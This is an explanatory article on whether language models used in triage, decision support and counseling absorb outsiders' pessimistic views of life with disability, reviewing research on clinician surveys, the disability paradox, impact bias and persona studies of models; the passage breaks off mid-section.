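# Disability quality-of-life bias in medical AI: triage, counseling and the outsider's view

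## What the question is and where medical AI meets disability

Disability quality-of-life bias is a systematic gap between how people without a given disability (outsiders) rate the quality of life with it and how people who have it (insiders) rate their own. Researchers have studied this gap among doctors and the general public for decades. A newer question is whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show the same bias, and whether that affects whom hospitals treat first and what patients hear about the life ahead of them.

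In a hypothetical case, a man is in intensive care three days after a diving accident. He has a complete spinal cord injury at C3, high in the neck, so he has no movement or feeling below it and depends on a ventilator. His doctor has to meet the family that afternoon and asks a chatbot to set out the options. The reply covers survival, the risk of pneumonia and the operation for a long-term airway. Then it adds that, given the poor quality of life to be expected, the family might reasonably choose comfort care. The doctor can check most of the reply against a source, but the remark about quality of life is an estimate of how good the man's life will be, and nothing in the reply shows where that estimate came from.

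Decisions of this kind are not rare. Shakil, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-supporting treatment in cervical spinal cord injury*, studied 5,070 adults with complete spinal cord injuries in the neck at 477 North American trauma centers. In 960 cases (18.9%), the record showed a decision to withdraw life-supporting treatment, withhold it or stop escalating it. Patients injured at C3 or above had about twice the odds of such a decision as patients injured lower in the neck, after adjustment for age, other injuries and other factors. The odds for the same patient also differed by a median factor of 1.5 between two randomly chosen hospitals. Many of these patients had other grave injuries, and more than half of the 960 arrived with a severely reduced level of consciousness, so the total is weak evidence of how often paralysis alone led to the decision.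 However, the 960 include 271 of the 2,504 patients who arrived fully conscious. The data do not show what anyone involved believed about life with tetraplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs).

Gardner, Theocleous and colleagues (1985) recorded insiders' views in *Ventilation or dignified death for patients with high tetraplegia*, which traced 37 patients of an English spinal injuries center who had needed a ventilator. Of the 21 still alive, 18 said they would want temporary ventilation again, two were undecided and one would have wished to die. The group was small, and only survivors could answer. But *Early Acute Management in Adults with Spinal Cord Injury*, a guideline from the Consortium for Spinal Cord Medicine, draws on a wider literature and says that "multiple studies suggest good quality of life after even high tetraplegia". When a patient asks to stop life support, it therefore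 advises delay if possible, inpatient rehabilitation, meetings with people who live in the community with a similar injury, and a trial of life outside the hospital. It also says that withdrawal may be ethically justified if the patient's choice stays clear and unwavering.

A chatbot reply that drew on this guideline would have prepared the doctor quite differently for the family meeting. But medical writing also includes papers such as *Moral and ethical considerations of early tracheostomy*, in which Miller, Misenhimer and colleagues (2025) recommend discussing the goals of care early after high neck injuries, "given the substantial change in quality of life". The advice may be sound, and life does change, but the phrase doesn't specify how large the change is a few years later or who is judging it.

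The patient may also be the one asking. *Temporizing after Spinal Cord Injury* (Volpe, Crites and Kirschner, 2015) discusses "Mr. C", a newly injured man who wanted his treatment withdrawn. It was unclear at first whether this was his authentic wish or came from discomfort and agitation. Someone in his position has the injury but almost no experience of living with it, so when he predicts what that life will be like, he is closer to an outsider than an insider.

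### What the terms mean

The two standard ways to think about disability are the medical model and the social model. The medical model treats a disability as a fact about a body or mind, such as a damaged spinal cord, and the natural response is treatment. The social model calls the spinal cord damage an impairment and attributes the disability to barriers such as stairs, employers and a lack of home care. Many people accept some of both. The difference matters for predictions, because a forecast for the diving accident patient based only on his spinal cord would leave out whether he can get a personal assistant.

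"Quality of life" is harder. Medicine has no agreed definition or measure of it, as Stahl (2025), in *Disability, Quality of Life, and Vitalism in End-of-Life Care*, points out, and people use the phrase for at least three things:

- **Functioning** is what a person can do. The Pediatric Quality of Life Inventory (PedsQL), for instance, scores how a health condition affects physical, emotional, social and school functioning.
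- **Health utility** is a number that expresses how desirable a state of health is. On the widely used EQ-5D scale, *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) explains, the number comes from "societal preference weights", and full health counts as 1, the maximum. Health economists multiply such numbers by years of life to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs.
- **Life satisfaction** is how well people think their own lives are going.

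Scores for functioning, utility and life satisfaction can differ without anyone making a mistake. Two years after the accident, the man might score very low on functioning, low on utility and high on satisfaction. His low functioning score is therefore not evidence of bias. Showing bias in the strict sense requires comparing two judgments of the same thing, such as an outsider's guess at his life satisfaction and his own answer. It is less clear whether a low utility score reflects bias, because the weights come from the preferences of the public, most of whom have never lived in the health states they are valuing.

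AI systems already produce judgments under this ambiguous label. Ghasemnejad, Argha and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents for Evidence Based Genetic Disease Severity Classification*, used GPT-4o to classify 10,652 gene-linked traits, to help laboratories choose genes for screening prospective parents and newborns. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists requires that a condition on a carrier-screening panel have a detrimental effect on quality of life. Working from PubMed abstracts and the PedsQL domains, the system rated 6,593 traits (61.9%) as affecting quality of life, including every trait in the intellectual disability category and 64 of 71 in hearing impairment. This is unsurprising as a statement about functioning, but it would be a strong claim about how satisfied deaf people are with their lives, and the PedsQL domains alone cannot support it. The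 system's categories agreed with expert labels on 90.4% of 898 traits. The severity tiers it used came from surveys of 192 health professionals.

Three medical tasks recur in the debate. Triage means deciding which patients get treatment first or, in severe scarcity, which get it at all. Ordinary triage is based on acuity, the urgency of a patient's present condition, so quality-of-life judgments have no official place in it. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians scores, rankings or recommendations. For spinal cord injury, the review *AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes models that forecast independence scores and recovery of walking, which are measures of functioning. Counseling means helping patients or parents understand their situation and decide what to do, and they often want to know about the quality of a future life.

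### How a language model learns

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers that encode nothing useful. Developers collect an enormous body of text, including websites, books, articles and forum posts, and split it into words and pieces of words. The training program gives the model the beginning of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the piece that actually follows more probable. It repeats this across the whole collection.

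The usual penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct piece. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. If nine in ten passages that begin in a certain way continue with something bleak about life on a ventilator, the model keeps its average penalty lowest by giving the bleak continuation a probability of 0.9. The penalty depends on what people wrote, not on whether they were right. The model can also take context into account, for example by learning that a forum for people with spinal injuries reads differently from a newspaper story about an accident.

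The next stage is post-training, which turns a text predictor into something that answers questions. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers. They also have people or other AI systems rate competing answers, and adjust the model toward the ones with high ratings. This can weaken or strengthen a tendency the model picked up from raw text, depending on what the raters prefer. Doctors often set the standard for health questions. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes work with hundreds of physicians on realistic scenarios and on rubrics that define a strong response, which the company uses to measure its models. That should help with dosages and warning signs. It is less clear that it guards against bias about quality of life, since 82% of physicians in a survey that Stahl cites believed that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of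 life.

Finally, a developer or hospital can change a model's answers without retraining it, by adding instructions or documents to its input. The effect can be large. In the genetics study by Ghasemnejad and colleagues, the same model chose the right category for only 73.2% of traits without the retrieved abstracts.

### Where these systems are in use

Consumer chatbots reach by far the most people. According to OpenAI, more than 300 million people a week brought health questions to ChatGPT as of July 2026, up from 230 million in January (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*). Users in the United States can now connect their medical records, so ChatGPT may have a user's diagnosis when they ask about their future. In a March poll, 32% of US adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year (Tanatarova,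 2026, *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*). The White House launched its own chatbot, America.gov, in late September, and Gounder (2026) asked it 37 questions on topics including autism and vaccines in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*.

Disabled people also use AI themselves. *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups with 20 disabled people, 17 of whom had used generative AI. Many were skeptical of it but kept using it because they needed to.

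Inside hospitals, much of the use so far is clerical. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) reports on a model built into the records system of a European university hospital. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information and get help with documentation. Direct contact with patients is at the trial stage. A Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital while physicians watched, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The physicians never had to stop a conversation for any of the preset safety reasons, but the study had no comparison group.

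Most of the evidence on AI in emergency departments concerns prediction models that calculate a risk score from a patient's data. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes an evaluation of an AI triage tool in actual use, in which nurses identified patients who needed critical care more accurately and patients moved through the department faster. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) pooled four studies of adult patients and found that such systems would rank a patient who went on to become critically ill above one who did not about 87% of the time. They also found that the equity results in this literature were projected from assumptions rather than observed, and they call for equity audits before routine use. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes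 first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that emergency rooms are only starting to test chatbots for triage.

Counseling about genetics and pregnancy looks less developed. A scoping review on language models and rare-disease patients is fairly titled *An Underexplored Frontier* (2026). Related projects include *SARHAchat* (2025), a chatbot from a US nursing school that counsels people on contraception before they see a clinician, and the planner for prenatal visits in *PATHFinder Agent for Tailored Prenatal Care* (2026). Balloli, Samuel and colleagues have tested the planner against expert rubrics but not yet in trials on people.

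### The argument in five premises

The worry about all these systems is an argument with several steps:

1. Outsiders misjudge how good life with a disability is.
2. Outsiders' judgments dominate the text from which language models learn.
3. Models absorb those judgments in training, and post-training does not remove them.
4. The absorbed judgments change outputs that matter, such as a place in a queue or the advice a family hears.
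5. Insiders' accounts, if developers used them, would correct the error.

The first four claims describe the problem, and the last is a proposed solution. Each can be false while the others are true, and evidence for one rarely supports the next.

Outsiders may not be wrong about every group of patients. *Quality of life of patients with traumatic spinal cord injuries* (Mugisa, Kironde and Mwaka, 2023) surveyed 103 patients at a Ugandan hospital and found that 87.4% had a poor perceived quality of life. Most were unemployed, 84.5% had medical complications, and the average time since injury was under two years. A pessimistic outsider would have been roughly right about these patients. On the social model, a lack of jobs and adequate care could largely explain this, but a chatbot that promised them a satisfying life would still mislead them. The study did not ask outsiders for their estimates,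 so it cannot show the size of any gap between those estimates and the patients' own ratings.

The premise about text could fail because insiders write too. When the magazine New Mobility covered the death of Tim Bowers, an American who chose to have his ventilator removed soon after a paralyzing fall, many people with spinal cord injuries (SCI) commented. One, injured high in the neck at 16, wrote that "there is quality of life with SCI". Comments like this may well be in training data, but how much they affect a model compared with everything outsiders write is an empirical question.

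A model trained on lopsided text will not necessarily be biased, because research in which disabled people report a good quality of life is also in print, and a model may reproduce it when asked directly. The obvious test is to have a model estimate the life satisfaction of people with a given disability and compare the estimate with what they report. Such measurements appear to be scarce, which is why much of the case for this bias rests on inference from other biases.

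A biased estimate in a model could also do little harm. A triage system that uses only blood pressure and breathing rate would rank patients the same way whatever its training text implied about using a wheelchair, and a doctor may ignore a gloomy sentence in a model's answer. But such judgments can enter treatment decisions without any AI. Stahl recounts the case of Michael Hickson, a man with quadriplegia and a brain injury who caught Covid-19 in 2020. His wife recorded a physician saying that aggressive treatment would be futile because Hickson did not have much quality of life. The care team did not put him on a ventilator, and he died. It is unclear whether a ventilator would have saved him.

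Insiders' accounts are an imperfect remedy for this bias because they come from people who survived and chose to speak, and they disagree with one another. A model trained to be upbeat about tetraplegia could pressure a patient who has thought it over and wants to stop treatment. Stahl notes that one can believe both that clinicians set the bar for an acceptable life too high for many disabled people and that some states are worse than death.

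## How people without a disability misjudge life with one

Researchers usually attribute the gap between outsiders' and insiders' ratings to impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly and how long an event or condition will affect well-being.

Measuring impact bias takes three ratings: how people feel without a condition, how they expect to feel with it, and how people who have it actually feel. Suppose people with two legs rate their happiness at 7 out of 10 and expect it to drop to 3 if they lost a leg, while people who have lost a leg rate theirs at 6. The predicted loss is 4 points and the actual loss is 1, so the impact bias is 3 points. Losing a leg does lower happiness in this example, and someone who predicted a 1-point loss would not be biased.

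Impact bias, an error in forecasting, differs from prejudice, a hostile or disrespectful attitude toward a group. A mother who loves her newly paralyzed son can badly overestimate his future misery. A doctor can also treat disabled people badly without making any forecast about their happiness. *‘I Am Not The Doctor For You’* (Lagu, Haywood and colleagues, 2022) analyzed focus groups in which some physicians said they had tried to discharge disabled patients from their practices, citing the demands of the work and poor payment for accommodations. Doctors' misconceptions about disability are usually not hostile, according to *Validated instruments used to measure attitudes of healthcare students and professionals*, but they can still cause harm. A doctor who assumes that a patient's life was already poor may withhold aggressive treatment for a new illness.

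According to *A curriculum to teach medical students to care for people with disabilities*, many disabled patients find that their doctors see them as "poor, suffering victims in need of pity". Such pity often comes from expecting life with a disability to be bad, but pity for a person in constant pain may rest on an accurate belief about their suffering.

It is also not a mistake to think that a condition is bad. People who have it can agree with outsiders that it is well worth avoiding and still disagree about how good life is with it. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes research in which people with a colostomy (a surgical opening through which the bowel empties into a bag) imagined having ten years to live and said how much of that time they would give up for normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 months,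 although their moods were similar to those of people without a colostomy. Many dialysis patients would give up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys.

### What clinicians expect and what patients report

The 82% figure that Stahl cites comes from a survey by Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2021). *Physicians’ Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* asked 714 practicing US physicians to compare the overall quality of life of people with significant disability with that of people without one, on a scale from "a lot better" to "a lot worse". Of these physicians, 82.4% chose "a little worse" or "a lot worse". The response rate was 61%. Having a significant disability, or a family member with one, seems to make little difference, since 84.0% of physicians in that group chose one of those two answers, against 81.7% of the rest.

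Iezzoni, who has multiple sclerosis, said in Harvard Gazette's *Doctors share views on patients with disability* that the result shows "erroneous assumptions". She also said that few doctors would say the same about racial minorities. She is probably right about what doctors feel free to say, but that does not make their answer about disability false. The published percentage combines "a little worse" with "a lot worse", the question covered every kind of disability at once, and the researchers had no ratings from disabled people for comparison. A doctor who chose "a little worse" could be right about the average. The survey is good evidence that pessimism is common among doctors, but only weak evidence of how wrong they are.

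A stricter test compares outsiders' expectations with insiders' answers. For *Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (1994), Gerhart, Koziol-McLain and colleagues surveyed 153 nurses, technicians and doctors who worked in emergency care at three major trauma centers. Only 18% imagined they would be glad to be alive with a severe spinal cord injury, compared with 92% who were glad to be alive in an earlier survey of 128 people living with a high-level injury. Only 17% of the staff expected an average or better quality of life, while 86% of the survivors reported one. Among the staff, 28% believed future quality of life should be a factor in deciding which interventions to provide, and 41% thought resuscitation after severe injuries was too aggressive.

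A person can be glad to be alive and still have a hard life. The self-esteem questions in *Uninformed Consent* (Gerhart and Corbet, 1995) allow a more informative comparison because the emergency staff answered them twice, once as themselves and once imagining that they had a spinal cord injury.

| Percentage who agreed that they | Staff, as themselves | Survivors | Staff, imagining the injury |
|---|---|---|---|
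| have worth as a person | 98 | 95 | 55 |
| are satisfied with themselves overall | 95 | 72 | 57 |
| sometimes feel useless | 50 | 73 | 91 |
| sometimes think they are no good | 26 | 39 | 83 |

On all four statements, the survivors did somewhat worse than the staff, but not as much worse as the staff expected to do after such an injury. The staff's error varied a great deal in size and was largest about whether they would still respect themselves. For satisfaction with oneself, the survivors were 23 points below the staff, who had expected a drop of 38. For feeling like a person of worth, the survivors were only 3 points below, and the staff had expected a drop of 43. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as age or income, so the injury may not account for the whole difference.

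Patients can face such expectations decades after becoming disabled. *Surrogate Wars* (Fiester, 2024) quotes the anthropologist William Peace, who had been paralyzed since youth and was hospitalized with a serious infection that would take a long time to heal. A clinician told him that he had the right to forgo antibiotics and that staff could keep him comfortable. Peace took this as a judgment that death would be better than the life ahead of him. Patients do have that right, and this is Peace's own account, so we can't be sure what the clinician believed.

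Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) gave this pattern its name in *The disability paradox*. They interviewed 153 people with disabilities and found that 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities reported an excellent or good quality of life. The paradox is that so many people say this about lives that most outsiders consider undesirable. People who rated their lives well described a balance between body, mind and spirit and good relations with those around them, which people who rated their lives poorly said they lacked. However, the interviews covered only people with disabilities, and nearly half of those with moderate to serious disabilities did not call their quality of life good.

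Iezzoni and colleagues consider the term outdated because it treats outsiders' expectations as the standard and implies that disabled people's satisfaction needs explaining. The evidence about forecasting supports this criticism.

### A forecasting experiment on dialysis

The most careful test of impact bias in this area studied people with kidney failure on hemodialysis, in which a machine filters the patient's blood, usually three times a week for about three hours. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) matched 49 dialysis patients with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments through the day. Each time, they recorded their mood just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). This method relies much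 less on memory than asking people how happy they have been lately.

The patients' mood averaged 0.70 and the healthy people's 0.83, a difference that could be due to chance. The healthy people then read a description of a dialysis patient's life and estimated how much of a week they would spend in each mood if they lived it. Their estimates averaged −0.38, which means they expected the life to be unpleasant on balance, although the patients reported that it was pleasant. They predicted a loss of 1.21 points, but the measured difference was 0.13, so the impact bias was 1.08 points on a scale that spans four.

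A small part of this error may have nothing to do with illness. The healthy people also underestimated their own mood, guessing 0.67 at the start of the week, when their ratings at the beeps averaged 0.83. If the same habit lowered their guesses about dialysis by the same amount, it would explain about a seventh of the error.

The patients were accurate about how they felt but seem to have overestimated how much happier they would be in good health. When they imagined never having had kidney disease, they put their mood at 1.16, well above what the healthy people actually recorded. People with a condition are more reliable judges of life with it than of what life would have been without it.

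Riis and colleagues had enough participants to detect a difference in mood of about 0.23 or more, so dialysis may well lower mood by a smaller amount that they missed. Only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part. The researchers gave a short questionnaire to most of those who declined, and those who completed it reported an average mood of 0.74, so the volunteers do not seem to have been unusually cheerful.

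Later studies that also sampled patients through the day found worse symptoms around dialysis. In *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment to Redefine Postdialysis Fatigue*, many of the 156 patients reported worse fatigue and mood after treatment sessions. *Diurnal and Daily Symptom Variation in Patients with End Stage Kidney Disease* found more symptoms on dialysis days than on other days. Both studies compare patients with themselves at different times, so neither contradicts the finding about average mood. An outsider who pictures a dialysis day as hard is partly right, but patients usually have four days a week without dialysis.

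### Why the forecasts go wrong

Suppose the sister of the man in the diving accident tries to picture his life in five years. She thinks mostly about what the injury takes away, such as walking, breathing unaided and holding a fork, although he may spend much of his week on things it leaves largely unaffected, such as conversation, music and following the news. Psychologists call this the focusing illusion. Riis and colleagues cite two earlier studies that make this intuitive explanation less plausible for this particular gap.

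An outsider may also assume that each loss will hurt as much in five years as it would at first. People adapt in practical ways, by finding new methods for old tasks. Graham (2021), in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, explains that they also adapt psychologically, by changing their goals, their priorities and even their idea of happiness. Experimental evidence indicates that outsiders overlook this adaptation. Loewenstein and Ubel describe an exercise in which people thought back to good and bad events in their own lives. They considered whether their feelings had grown stronger or weaker over time, and whether the long-term effect was larger or smaller than they would have predicted. Afterward they rated life with paraplegia or a below-knee amputation higher. Since the exercise was about their own past, it probably worked by reminding them of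 something they already knew.

The same exercise led people to expect a happier life with a disability, but it had no significant effect on how much life or safety they would trade to avoid one.

Finally, the sister may picture the accident and the first night in intensive care, which are vivid, instead of an ordinary day in the fifth year. Riis and colleagues suggest that patients make the same mistake in reverse, imagining the joy of a cure instead of years of ordinary health. The evidence that outsiders make this mistake is weaker. Telling them to imagine a later period does not seem to be enough to correct their estimates. In the dialysis experiment, most of the healthy participants were told to imagine that they had been patients for at least a year, and their estimates still averaged −0.35.

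A hypothetical example shows how large these errors can be. If an injury lowers mood by 2 points at first and the loss then halves every year, the average loss over ten years is about 0.3 points. Someone who assumes the initial loss will last the whole decade predicts an average of 2 points, about seven times the actual loss. If adaptation is only partial and the loss levels off at half a point, the average is about 0.7 points, and the same forecast is still nearly three times the actual loss. Other people can therefore greatly overestimate a loss even when some of it is lasting.

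Patients make such forecasts too. Pols and Limburg (2015), in *A Matter of Taste?*, followed Dutch patients with ALS, a disease that progressively destroys the ability to move, and asked how they felt about having a feeding tube. Beforehand, patients saw the tube as a symbol of deterioration and put off the decision as long as they could. Later, it could relieve complaints and worries. Some patients refused it because they felt it disfigured them. These patients already lived with ALS, but they first considered the tube as outsiders, with no experience of living with one.

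### Whether insiders' ratings can be trusted

All of this evidence depends on taking disabled people's reports more or less at face value, but patients may claim to be happier than they are, particularly to the people who look after them. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a telephone survey of people with Parkinson's disease that tested this. Half were told that the call came from the clinic that treated them. The others were told only that university researchers were asking people in the area about life satisfaction, so they did not know that the callers were aware of their illness. Both groups reported the same high satisfaction.

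Response shift is harder to deal with. After their health changes, people may change what they mean by a point on a rating scale. A man with emphysema who rates his life at 70 out of 100 may be comparing himself with sicker patients, while a healthy person who guesses 50 may be comparing him with someone who can hike. The two might agree about what his life is like and still give different ratings.

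Loewenstein and Ubel report a way to check whether patients rate their illness higher than healthy people do only because they have become more generous with the scale. Patients with diabetes or emphysema and people without these illnesses first rated 26 other circumstances, among them dandruff, a long commute, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia. Then they rated the illness. The patients did not give the other hardships higher scores than healthy people did, which they would have done if they had become more generous with the scale. They also ranked their own illness as less severe relative to the other circumstances than healthy people did, and a ranking does not depend on how people interpret the scale's numbers.

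This is strong evidence that response shift isn't the whole explanation, but it covers only two illnesses, and neither is a form of paralysis. The same researchers found that people do recalibrate in other settings. For instance, older people interpret "perfect health" differently from younger people, so they report less decline than they otherwise would. Riis and colleagues thought it unlikely that people in their experiment used the mood scale differently, but could not rule it out.

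A person's ratings can also change because they come to care about different things. An ALS patient who stops minding how a feeding tube looks has not misread the scale. Some philosophers would give the patient's report less weight because they consider this contentment an adaptive preference, but the report could still be accurate.

Ratings of life satisfaction made soon after an injury call for more caution than later ones, because some of that satisfaction may depend on hope for a recovery that never comes. *Feeling Trapped and Optimistic*, a paper on ventilator patients with spinal cord injuries, cites earlier research in which 86.9% of people with such injuries hoped for full recovery and only 25.1% thought their injury was likely to be permanent. Those with more hope were also more satisfied with their lives.

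The hardest problem to solve is that researchers can survey only people who are alive and able to answer. In the English ventilator study by Gardner and colleagues, 16 of the 37 patients had died. If all 16 would have refused a ventilator the second time, the share who would accept one again drops from 86% to 49%. Even this worst case is much higher than the emergency staff's expectations would suggest, although the questions were different. But the figure leaves out people who died before they reached the center. Researchers also exclude people for practical reasons. Riis and colleagues left out patients who were blind, deaf or illiterate or had dementia, and Mavaddat, Sadler and colleagues (2021), in *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, left out stroke survivors with severe language or cognitive problems. High ratings from the people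 surveyed are poor evidence about these groups.

### How large the gap is, and for whom

The gap is very large for high spinal cord injury and dialysis, where researchers have measured the views of people with and without the condition. Emergency staff's expectations differed from the answers of people with the injury by about 70 percentage points, and the gap in the dialysis experiment was more than a quarter of the mood scale. Other measures show smaller gaps. In a 1978 study that Riis and colleagues cite, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, and healthy people estimated it at 0.39.

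The percentages also depend heavily on which ratings researchers group together. *Identification and relationship of quality of life and self-care ability* covers 392 Chinese patients with spinal cord injuries, of whom 47% had a good or excellent quality of life and 51% a moderate one. A researcher could report that 47% had at least a good quality of life or that 98% had at least a moderate one. The 86% of survivors in the American comparison who reported an "average or better" quality of life also includes people who rated theirs as average.

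The gap is an average, and adaptation is "neither universal nor complete", as Loewenstein and Ubel write, citing the psychologist Richard Lucas. In *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, Hashmi, Keating and colleagues (2024) followed 3,724 Australians who reported a disability in 2011, for up to ten years. Of these, 33% kept a high quality-of-life score throughout, 36.5% kept a low one, 18.9% started in the middle and improved, and 11.6% declined.

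However, this study cannot show how well people adapt to becoming disabled, because everyone in it already had a disability at the start. The score is also a health utility built from items such as pain, physical functioning and vitality, so a person in pain scores lower however satisfied they are with life. The study is more useful for comparing kinds of disability. After adjustment for age, income and other factors, the odds of being in the low rather than the high group were about six times as high for people with a psychosocial disability (one related to mental health) as for people without one. The ratio was about 3.5 for physical disability and 1.5 for sensory disability, such as deafness or blindness. Higher income was associated with a lower risk of being in the low group. An outsider who expects a poor quality of life is therefore more likely to be right about someone with severe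 depression than about someone who is deaf.

Pain and fatigue can matter more than visible disability to how people rate their own health. Mavaddat and colleagues interviewed 28 people four to six months after a stroke. Eight rated their health as good or excellent despite significant physical disability, and seven rated it as fair or poor although they had little disability. An outsider judging by visible disability would have misjudged both groups. The seven who gave low ratings tended to describe pain, tiredness, low mood and anxiety about the future.

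Circumstances matter as well. Fellinghauer, Reinhardt and colleagues (2012), in *Explaining the disability paradox*, analyzed a survey of 18,760 people in Switzerland to see which factors were still related after accounting for all the others. Impairment was linked to how healthy people felt only indirectly, through social support, marriage, income, work and similar factors, and through whether people could manage everyday activities. They conclude that the paradox seems to disappear once context is considered. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a single survey at one point in time, particularly since it counted poor sleep and lack of energy as impairments, and more than 70% of participants had at least one impairment. But it fits the Ugandan patients of Mugisa and colleagues, most of whom had no job and rated their lives as poor, and *Perception of facing life's challenges in patients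 with spinal cord injury*, in which 25 Iranian patients described persistent depression, lost work and a lack of financial and social support. Low ratings in such conditions are probably accurate.

Two American legal cases show how much a person's wish to go on living with a disability can depend on support. Gerhart and Corbet describe Kenneth Bergstedt, who had lived with quadriplegia and a ventilator for more than 20 years in his parents' care. His mother was dead and his father was apparently dying when he asked a Nevada court for permission to have someone sedate him and disconnect the ventilator. He feared life without his father. Larry McAfee won the same right in Georgia but chose not to use it after other long-term survivors sent him ideas and people in the community offered help.

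For people who cannot communicate, the size of the gap is unknown. Graham discusses patients who show no response at the bedside but can follow instructions inside a brain scanner. Many doctors and philosophers presume that such a life is not worth living. Graham argues that their confidence is unjustified, given how often healthy people misjudge life with other severe disabilities. Graham also accepts that good ratings from people with those disabilities do not show that these patients would rate their own lives as good. One man whom doctors had presumed vegetative for 12 years answered yes-or-no questions by imagining different tasks in the scanner. According to his answers, he was not in pain and enjoyed watching hockey on television.

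## How an outsider's view can enter a language model

Outsiders' misjudgments could reach a language model through the text it learns to predict, the people who rate its answers in post-training, or the tests its developers use to compare versions. The most detailed account concerns the training text.

### Who writes about disability

Relatives, reporters, doctors and novelists all write about blindness, and most of them can see. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue that models cannot easily tell such accounts from those of insiders, because online text rarely shows who wrote it. A blind woman reviewing a restaurant has little reason to mention that she is blind, so a model learns nothing about blind people from her review. Text that contains the words "blind person" may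 well have a sighted author.

A model therefore learns about blindness mainly from passages that mention it. These leave out much of blind people's ordinary lives, even when blind people wrote them. The effect could resemble the focusing illusion. It is plausible that outsiders write most of the text about disability, but Wang and colleagues did not count how much comes from insiders.

The mix of authors in the training text affects a model's predictions, as a made-up example shows. Suppose sighted people write 80% of the passages that mention blindness, and blind people write the rest. If 70% of the passages by sighted people and 20% of those by blind people describe blindness as a misfortune, then 60% of all the passages do (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that can't tell the authors apart will learn to give that description a probability of about 0.6. If other clues suggest that the writer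 is blind, such as the layout of a forum for blind people, the probability can fall toward 0.2. The phrase "as a blind person" is a weaker clue, because sighted novelists write it too.

Training on text would reproduce this 60–40 split without exaggerating it, but the split can become more lopsided when the model generates an answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's word choices are. At the lowest setting, the model always picks the most likely next piece of text, so a description that appears in 60% of the passages could turn up in nearly every answer.

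In post-training, a rater may then have to choose between two answers about life on a ventilator. A rater who expects such a life to be miserable may prefer the bleaker answer because it seems more honest, while one who thinks a chatbot should be kind may prefer the more cheerful answer, whether or not it is accurate.

### Members and imitators

To test their account, Wang and colleagues compared models with 3,200 people in the United States. They wanted to know whether a model speaking as a member of a group sounds like actual members or like non-members imagining they are members, which is called out-group imitation. The study covered 16 identities, including impaired vision (blindness, low vision or color blindness) and ADD or ADHD. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 non-members answered as they imagined a member would.

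The researchers told each of four models to speak from the perspective of a person with a particular identity living in America, and collected 100 answers to every question. One question was what it is like to be a person with that identity in American society today. For the disability groups, two more questions were about opinions on immigration and climate change.

The researchers first removed words that named the identity, so that these could not decide the result. They then used six measures of whether a model's answers were closer to the members' or the imitators'. Two counted shared words and phrases, and two used a program that converts sentences into numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The last two compared scores on a five-point scale. For the question about American society, the score measured how challenging the answer made life seem.

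In 18 of the 24 comparisons for that question (six measures for each of four models), the answers from the persona with impaired vision were significantly closer to those of the imitators than to those of people with impaired vision. For the two political questions, the same was true in 27 of 48 comparisons. Wang and colleagues report the resemblance in all four models. GPT-4, for example, began an answer about immigration by mentioning "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", though people with impaired vision presumably have opinions on immigration that are unrelated to their eyesight. The persona with ADD or ADHD did not show the pattern, so the result does not extend to disability in general.

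Wang and colleagues suggest that the pattern affects groups that outsiders discuss more than members do. Two other results fit this explanation. Non-binary personas also resembled imitators on both kinds of question, and the White persona did so on the question about life in America, in 23 of 24 comparisons. White Americans are not a marginalized group, but they seldom describe themselves as White, so much of the text that mentions whiteness may come from other people. When the researchers replaced "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, most models' answers moved closer to what Black men had written, perhaps because names often appear next to what their owners write. Names can't be used this way for blindness because they don't reveal it.

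The experiment is good evidence about whose voice these models imitated but weaker evidence about quality of life, because an answer can be closer to an imitator's without being gloomier. Members and imitators did not differ significantly in many of the groups, so some of the differences in closeness may be small. The impaired-vision category also combines blind people with colorblind people, whose lives may have little in common. The five-point scores are not fully comparable, because people scored their own answers while GPT-3.5 scored the models'.

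The models are also old, since Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models in the summer of 2023. One of the small models was trained on data without moralizing answers, so post-training on such answers can't be the whole cause. The researchers predicted that newer models would have the same problem as long as developers trained them the same way on the same kind of text.

### What newer models predict

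Later studies have tested parts of this prediction with other methods. In *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) used stereotypes that Reddit users reported about themselves to study how abstract a model's language becomes when it takes on a persona. They concluded that personas represent social groups poorly and may spread stereotypes while seeming to speak in a marginalized group's voice.

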